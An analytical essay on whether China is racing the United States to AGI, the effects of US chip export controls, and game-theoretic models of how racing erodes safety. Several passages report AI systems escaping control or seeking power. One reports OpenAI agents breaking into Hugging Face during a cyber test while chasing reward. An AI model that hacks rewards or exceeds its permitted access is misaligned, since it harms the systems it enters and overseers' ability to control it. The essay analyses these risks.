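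Some Chinese companies are much more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, talks about research on superintelligence and wants to lead the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. His reasons are commercial. He argues that because wages make up about half of the world's GDP, AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Others are more doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who says today's best models are far from AGI.

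These statements expose a double standard. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has a Manhattan Project for AGI, yet critics of the race narrative often cite China's lack of one as evidence against a race. In the United States, the race to AGI is between companies, and Chinese companies have entered it too, with far less money.

China's state funding and military programmes are limited evidence that it is racing to build AGI. A government fund for the semiconductor industry raised $47 billion in its third round, but China would want its own chips for cars, phones and missiles even if it weren't pursuing AGI. Military AI doesn't require AGI either. The Chinese military uses that American officials cited when they restricted chip exports in 2022 depend on narrower systems.

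### Official talk of superintelligence

Chinese officials now discuss very powerful AI openly, mostly as a danger. A 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before doing so, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

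On November 16, 2026, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further, publishing an article that warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown.

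The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argued that nobody worries about such risks without thinking the technology is possible. This reasonable argument makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders consider superintelligence an American fantasy. But they could fear the technology without planning to build it first. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable.

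They don't intend to hold it back, either. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI and once briefed Xi on the subject, said in Hong Kong that development came first and fears should not lead to limits on AI progress. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, adds that Gao would restrict only systems that might escape their design limits or change their own goals.

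Chinese labs have begun to talk about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". According to ChinaTalk, though, Chinese scientists generally don't expect the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that many in Silicon Valley do.

### Could there be a secret programme?

Public documents are poor evidence of what a government wants to hide. America's published economic plans would not have revealed the original Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges this limit by saying that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". Chinese officials also have a reason to sound relaxed, since openly pursuing superintelligence would strengthen the case for export controls.

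Documents can also mislead in the other direction. Qian complains that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy papers for achievements. A city that announces an AGI plan may mainly be trying to attract investment.

Some Chinese behaviour does suggest that officials consider AI sensitive. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* recounts that laboratory leaders at a Shanghai conference that month said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models. Neither the travel advice nor the possible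 access limits reveal a belief in AGI, because a government would take such steps to protect any valuable technology.

China could easily hide its intentions, but it would struggle to hide a huge training programme, which would need chips it is short of and a large site that satellites could photograph. In 2025 ChinaTalk suggested that analysts watch for a drastic concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. The tone has since changed somewhat, but there is still no sign of the concentration, which would be stronger evidence because it is more expensive than a change of tone.

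### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

The sceptical case is best known by the title of an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He calls it a fiction that China is racing the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and dominate the world. He still considers it plausible, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI will reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

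He and Kristy Loke made the argument about China in more detail in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of the country's influential policy advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that it was unclear whether the top leaders wanted AGI. They concluded that China was "not presently racing".

The word "presently" matters because they were writing before the new Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* article. Their claim that China's leaders had not made AGI a target has held up better than the impression that the leaders weren't thinking about it. "Fiction" is also too strong a word for a story that includes real Chinese companies. The word does fit the claim that Beijing is directing a national sprint for lasting dominance, for which there is still very little evidence.

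### How Chinese scholars describe the race

Chinese scholars who address Americans tend to reject the description of AI development as a race. At a Davos panel on China's AI+ policy, Gong Ke said "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in the policy document, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University calls the race narrative "deeply misleading" and argues that both countries rely on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders, so one side's progress isn't simply the other's loss.

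That is a good description of how people make AI, but it doesn't rule out that China is trying to win. Xiao accepts that the competition will continue. China's leaders use competitive language at home as well, and in February 2025 Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, however, has said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

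Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American calls for caution have also been poorly received. When the heads of leading American AI companies proposed moderating the pace in September 2026, the state-run China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

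### Which race China is running

Diffusion fits Chinese behaviour best. The government has a national plan for it, deadlines, and binding rules in schools. Another speaker on the Davos panel described it as a race that would be won by whoever transformed the economy first. But China's milestones measure its own progress, so it could meet them all even if the United States did better.

China is also competing for users abroad. Its companies give away strong models and sell cloud services in emerging markets. In July 2026 Xi presented a new international AI organisation with 29 founding signatories, based in Shanghai and aimed largely at developing countries. This resembles the contest for market share that Trump's advisers describe. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, it would give up some of that market to protect a technological lead or its own security.

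The US and China are also competing in military AI, though there is more public evidence of what China wants to build than of how well its systems work. In September 2026 a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race, but governments often make such appeals while arming themselves.

"Race to AGI" is the least accurate description of what the Chinese state is doing. Beijing funds some AGI research and has started to plan for the dangers of superintelligence, but it has not concentrated its chips, set a target date for AGI or spent on anything like the American scale. The description fits DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba much better. One of them could reach AGI without an order from Xi, and the state would then have to decide what to do with it.

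## Have the chip controls slowed China's AI?

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, and several of them say so. It is harder to tell how much the shortage has held back their models, because they have found ways around it and nobody knows what they would have built with all the chips they wanted.

Supporters of the controls might hope for fewer chips in China, weaker Chinese models, slower adoption of AI by the Chinese military or a longer American lead, but fewer chips don't guarantee the other three. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, even though the United States owned far more chips, and better ones. RAND still expected the extra compute to matter because it would help transform the American economy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues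 instead that the controls' real target is advanced AI and that chips are only a means to it. By that standard, the controls have failed if a Chinese laboratory builds an excellent model with few chips.

The military aim was the main reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the controls in 2022. Success on that aim is the hardest to judge, because outsiders can't test the Chinese army's systems the way they test a chatbot. A weapons laboratory may also need far fewer chips than a company with hundreds of millions of users, so smugglers could keep it supplied even if the rest of the country had too few.

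### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its most powerful, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's upper limit is 6 per cent.

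Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that BIS restricted in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by working out where the memory for each type of chip would come from.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
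|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six will use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only this memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR around slower memory because it couldn't get enough of the fast kind, which is some of the best evidence that a particular American rule has worked.

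The 4 per cent figure understates China's strength. Epoch AI counted only Huawei, but Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips from earlier years. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and estimated their power use from the cooling equipment. It combined this with company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips that Huawei probably installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site the equivalent of 81,000 H100s,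 about 5 per cent of the Memphis site's 1.5 million, rising to 104,000, or about 7 per cent, in late December if another building opens on time. Because China spreads its chips over many smaller sites, the comparison is a better guide to how large a model one Chinese site could train than to the country's total compute.

Horinger is not a purely Chinese achievement either. Epoch AI thinks it runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

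Huawei's shortage also weakens David Sacks's case for selling Nvidia chips to China, since imports can take revenue from Huawei only if they leave it with unsold chips. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that Huawei's planned output would fall short of demand and that the price of its 950PR chip had risen by about 20 per cent. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Even the 880,000 or so chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have equalled Huawei's entire output for the year.

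### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in models is much smaller. In May the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks and analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

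pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind, because DeepSeek chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data by accident. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, but CAISI committed to its tests in advance.

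Percentages can understate the US lead over China, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford's estimate of a 2.7 per cent gap. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, which The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) presented as a reason to question the controls. Bloomberg's figure came from the LiveBench ranking, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

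The comparison looked quite different by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. By then, American companies had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had changed its method.

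The result also depends on which skill is tested. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But British and American government testers found the model significantly worse than the latest leading models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

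The lag of Chinese models behind American ones has been fairly steady over several years. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The British institute's estimate for open models fell from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So Chinese developers roughly kept pace while BIS tightened its rules.

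China's seven-month lag doesn't show whether the controls worked. Without them, China might have drawn level. But Epoch AI also finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so British, French and Japanese developers trailed too, even though they could buy Nvidia's best chips.

Chinese models are also better than the country's supply of chips would suggest. If the compute needed for frontier training grows fivefold a year, the leader needs about 2.6 times as much as a developer seven months behind (5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6). Bernstein estimates that the United States had seven times as much compute in total as China. The comparison is rough, because national totals include chips used to run models as well as to train them. Efficient methods, distillation and the use of American chips outside China probably explain part of the difference.

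### Smuggling and renting

Smuggled memory has helped Huawei, but more of it wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI imagined a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could buy at home. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and Huawei's output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Smuggled Nvidia chips are hard to count, and rented ones are even harder. In May 2026 *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that Chinese customers could rent as much computing power as they liked, even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cloud companies did not publish how much they rented to China and, as far as the essay's author knew, did not report it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't enforce its controls properly unless cloud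 companies have to identify their customers.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is the closest thing to a test of how much this renting mattered. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The company has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, the Korean broadcaster SBS reported.

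If Moonshot is right, one of China's best laboratories had been training its models on chips that the controls were supposed to deny it. The gap measured up to 2026 is therefore the result of a leaky ban, and is weak evidence of what a strict one would do.

Most of the rule's effects are still forecasts, though. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, but the rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly have caused much of that delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on American companies' better defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the two measures affect different stages of development. Developers have trouble refining a model between major releases without distillation, and they need rented compute for the long first stage of training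 a new flagship model. The rule also allows exceptions, because BIS will judge licence requests case by case.

Tom's Hardware warns that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. SBS traces that number to an internal DeepSeek estimate of what would happen if American companies blocked distillation completely, so it doesn't measure the effect of the chip controls.

### Did the controls make China self-reliant?

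Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek relied on the H800, a slightly weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. R1 therefore shows what clever engineers can do with such chips, but it is poor evidence that they can do without American chips altogether.

DeepSeek then tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek had more success with V4, released in April 2026, which it adapted to Huawei's chips. It gave Huawei early access to the model but refused Nvidia the same access. Tom's Hardware reported in May that DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips.

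Running a model is easier than training one because a company can divide its users' questions among many separate groups of chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, China has already taken the important step of training a large model on its own chips, though that doesn't mean the model matches the best ones.

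The controls clearly helped Huawei find customers. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. One of its chairmen, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put his company's share of the Chinese market for AI processors at zero, which is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of weaker chips it sold in the region in the three months to October.

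The latest restrictions had the same effect. On November 19, the day the overseas rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that Chinese chips would support all of the company's training. The next day the head of the start-up MiniMax told staff that it would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster.

Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls of October 2022. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that it was a national priority in the 2016 science plan and the 2021 Five-Year Plan. The State Council also listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in its 2017 AI plan. The controls made self-reliance more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. Before the controls, a Chinese cloud company that could buy the best Nvidia chips had little commercial reason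 to put up with Huawei's less mature software.

The slow H200 sales are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what developers want, though they are sometimes taken as a sign that China no longer needs American chips. American companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar chips, which they would hardly have done without interested buyers. According to UDN, Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported in May that Washington's conditions and customs disputes also held up deliveries. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever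 they can get them.

Those developers still complain of shortages. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) found Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations. Qian adds that scarce compute leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit from American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the one real problem was making enough of them, which he expected to take about five years to ease. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind. Even by Liang's estimate, China will be short of chips during the years when believers in a race to AGI expect it to be decided.

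### A study of the turn to open models

Jin and colleagues looked for a different response to the restrictions, a shift by Chinese programmers towards open models and the tools for running them. Restrictions might cause this shift because a foreign government can't easily take away an open-weight model once a developer has downloaded it.

The researchers counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To fork a project is to make your own copy of it. They examined the weeks around four American decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared the change in Chinese forks with the change in American ones, first for projects connected with large language models (LLMs) and then for other projects. Subtracting the second result from the first is meant to remove anything that affected Chinese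 programmers in general:

effect = (change in China − change in US)ₗₗₘ − (change in China − change in US)ₒₜₕₑᵣ

Weekly forks of LLM projects rose by 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. It was largest around the export controls, as the researchers' theory predicts. They also found that after 2022 Chinese scientists published more, relative to Americans, on ways to save computing power.

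The study's weakest point is its method for identifying programmers in China. The researchers didn't know where the programmers were, so they assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China and the rest to the United States. Those 18 hours must include forks by a great many programmers in India and Europe. The longer window also makes the "Chinese" count larger to begin with. If interest in language models rose by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese count would rise by more forks than the American one, and the comparison with other projects would not remove that difference.

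The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice as a shock to China's supply of chips, because it mainly subsidised American factories and research. The figures on efficiency research are counts of papers, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway. A popular model released in the same few weeks could also produce a jump in forks.

Jin and colleagues say only that the controls are "associated with" the turn to open models. Their results are consistent with programmers reacting to news of restrictions. They don't show that the controls caused China's open-model boom, which already had government support, or that the boom has made Chinese AI stronger than it would otherwise have been.

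### Retaliation with minerals

The controls have also given China a reason to restrict its own exports of critical raw materials. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in these materials and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. On December 3, 2024, a day after BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips and optical equipment, and antimony in ammunition and batteries.

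Rare earths gave China stronger leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to China in July 2025 to a deal on magnets, so pressure over minerals helped undo one of the chip controls. China had restricted rare earths that spring mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, so it would be unfair to blame the chip policy for all the damage. Still, a government that restricts chips has to expect the other side to look for something to restrict in return, and China had already found that it could use rare earths.

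### No China without the controls

The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how China's AI would have developed if it had kept its access to American chips. Comparing the periods before and after the controls is also hard, because Epoch AI's record of the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first controls and the release of ChatGPT. In the same years, American companies outspent Chinese ones many times over, which would have helped them stay ahead with or without the controls.

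The effects may also be delayed, and some may offset others. Chinese companies could rely for a while on stockpiled memory, chips they already owned and rented computing power, so a rule from 2022 or 2024 might do most of its damage in 2027. The controls have also encouraged China's chip industry, which might make up for some of that damage in the 2030s.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. On Moonshot's usual schedule, its next major release would come in January. If its next flagship, Kimi K4, doesn't appear until the middle of the year, as one insider expects, supporters of the controls will credit the November rule. They may be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder in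 the same months, which could also explain a delay.

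## Does treating AI as a race make it more dangerous?

Competition can make AI more dangerous whether or not people call it a race, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to test less and release sooner. Critics of race framing add that describing AI as a contest with one winner makes governments more likely to treat it as one. Theory supports both claims, but the evidence that competition leads people to take less care is mostly indirect, and the evidence that the wording affects how governments act is even weaker.

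### How talk of a race could start one

Treating AI as a race can change a government's choice because it can lead the government to believe that its rival is more likely to race and that winning is more valuable. The payoffs below are invented numbers that illustrate this. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

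| Your choice | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain yourself | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival races, restraint is worth 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so racing is better only when p is above 50 per cent. A government that puts the probability at 40 per cent should hold back. If speeches and advertisements persuade it that the probability is 60 per cent, it should race, even though the rival has done nothing new. The rival may notice and reason the same way. The prediction is then self-fulfilling, because both countries race and get 1 instead of 3, and both can say that they were right about the other.

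If officials come to value racing alone at 4 because they believe the winner will dominate the world, racing is always the better choice. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Reassurance about the rival's intentions would no longer help, so exaggerating the prize can do more lasting harm than exaggerating the threat.

Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 2 a trust dilemma and the version with a payoff of 4 a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, it agrees with supporters of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But a machine that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control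 of it. To provide such an advantage, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop controls. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. If all this is right, a government should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

The case for restraint depends heavily on the size of these dangers, as their own payoffs show. They assign 10 to mutual restraint, 1 to mutual racing, 2 to racing alone and 0 to restraint alone (their table swaps the last two, which contradicts their text). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, which is reassuring only if 10 is about right.

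In another example, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it put the Chinese chance at 5 per cent, it would not build one. The government's decision depends on its beliefs about China, which are the beliefs that race framing is most likely to change.

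Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put both beliefs into one model. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a state wins after racing, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control. If it wins after pausing, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both sides C. A state's expected payoff is:

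P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), and r is the rival's. The table applies the researchers' formulas to two evenly matched states and assumes a low level of technological uncertainty, which the researchers also use.

| Winner's advantage | Both race | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both pause |
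|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 (winner takes all) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

A government that thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good (C = 1) will race regardless of what China does if it believes Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins". If it instead thinks the loser would keep 30 per cent of the benefit, it will pause as long as it expects China to pause too.

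The model's assumptions favour pausing, however. A state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then always safe, which assumes that a pause is certain to solve the control problem. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of researchers' guesses. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but one of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

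### Why competitors cut corners

Developers also have to decide how much testing to do, which is rarely a simple choice between racing and pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision, and a lot of later work builds on it.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

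The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

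se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, but falls as μ grows because skill then decides the winner more than corner-cutting does. The next table gives the chance in four cases, calculated from the researchers' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
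|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind is under pressure to be less careful. Even an accurate intelligence report that China has nearly caught up could therefore make American developers more reckless. When there is little enmity between teams, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

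In this model, race framing matters most through its effect on enmity, e, which equals 1 for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they warn that it could lead officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt and Wang had both earlier told Washington that it had to win the race.

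The percentages are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams know how risky their choices are and that safety work never helps a team to win. The second assumption is doubtful, because armed forces and companies get more use out of AI that behaves predictably, as the Action Plan argued. Competition can therefore encourage safety work when that work makes the product more useful.

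The harder advanced AI is to control, the more harm corner-cutting would do. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for good results, and models sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The Triple Risk paper, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, cites the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident doesn't show that rivalry with China caused the failure, but developers need time to find and fix such behaviour, and a close race leaves them less of it. Researchers still disagree about how likely a superintelligence would be to seek power against human wishes. A 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, quoted in the paper, concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either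 way.

### Would a bigger lead make AI safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. In 2024 he argued that the United States should get well ahead of China so that it could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on safety.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support. When all the teams know one another's capability, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 30 per cent, while a lead of 1 allows the team to be completely careful. If chip controls widen the lead, they could make the leader safer as well as stronger.

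Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American safety rules or be disarmed with tolerable harm. The US government would also have to care about using its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for doing so. That is somewhat unfair, since the Action Plan proposed research on controlling AI. But the plan didn't specify how far ahead American companies should be before slowing down, and the people Qian asked in Washington couldn't say either.

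A bigger problem with the argument is that American companies are racing one another. In the model, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead over the second team, whatever country that team is in. If Google is close behind OpenAI, a lead of several months over DeepSeek gives OpenAI little room to be careful, and chip controls on China don't change how close Google is.

Domestic rivalry seems to have affected safety already. A CNAS report, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found that competition over ChatGPT had pushed companies to compromise their safety standards. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause also criticized laboratories for cutting corners to release products sooner.

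A single national project would let the United States use its lead, because the American teams would no longer have to fear one another. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams for this reason. But Katzke and Futerman think a government project to build superintelligence would alarm China most. Rules that bind all American developers equally would reduce the domestic pressure without provoking China in this way, though the United States would still lose some of its lead.

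### The risk of holding back alone

If a careful country stops developing AI, a careless one may build superintelligence first. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". In 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case against banning superintelligence, citing Alibaba's plans to build it.

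The model by Roussel and colleagues shows that this worry can be reasonable. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides race, and C is 2. The leader would then prefer to pause whatever its rival does, but the follower would prefer to race. If each side acts on its preference, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

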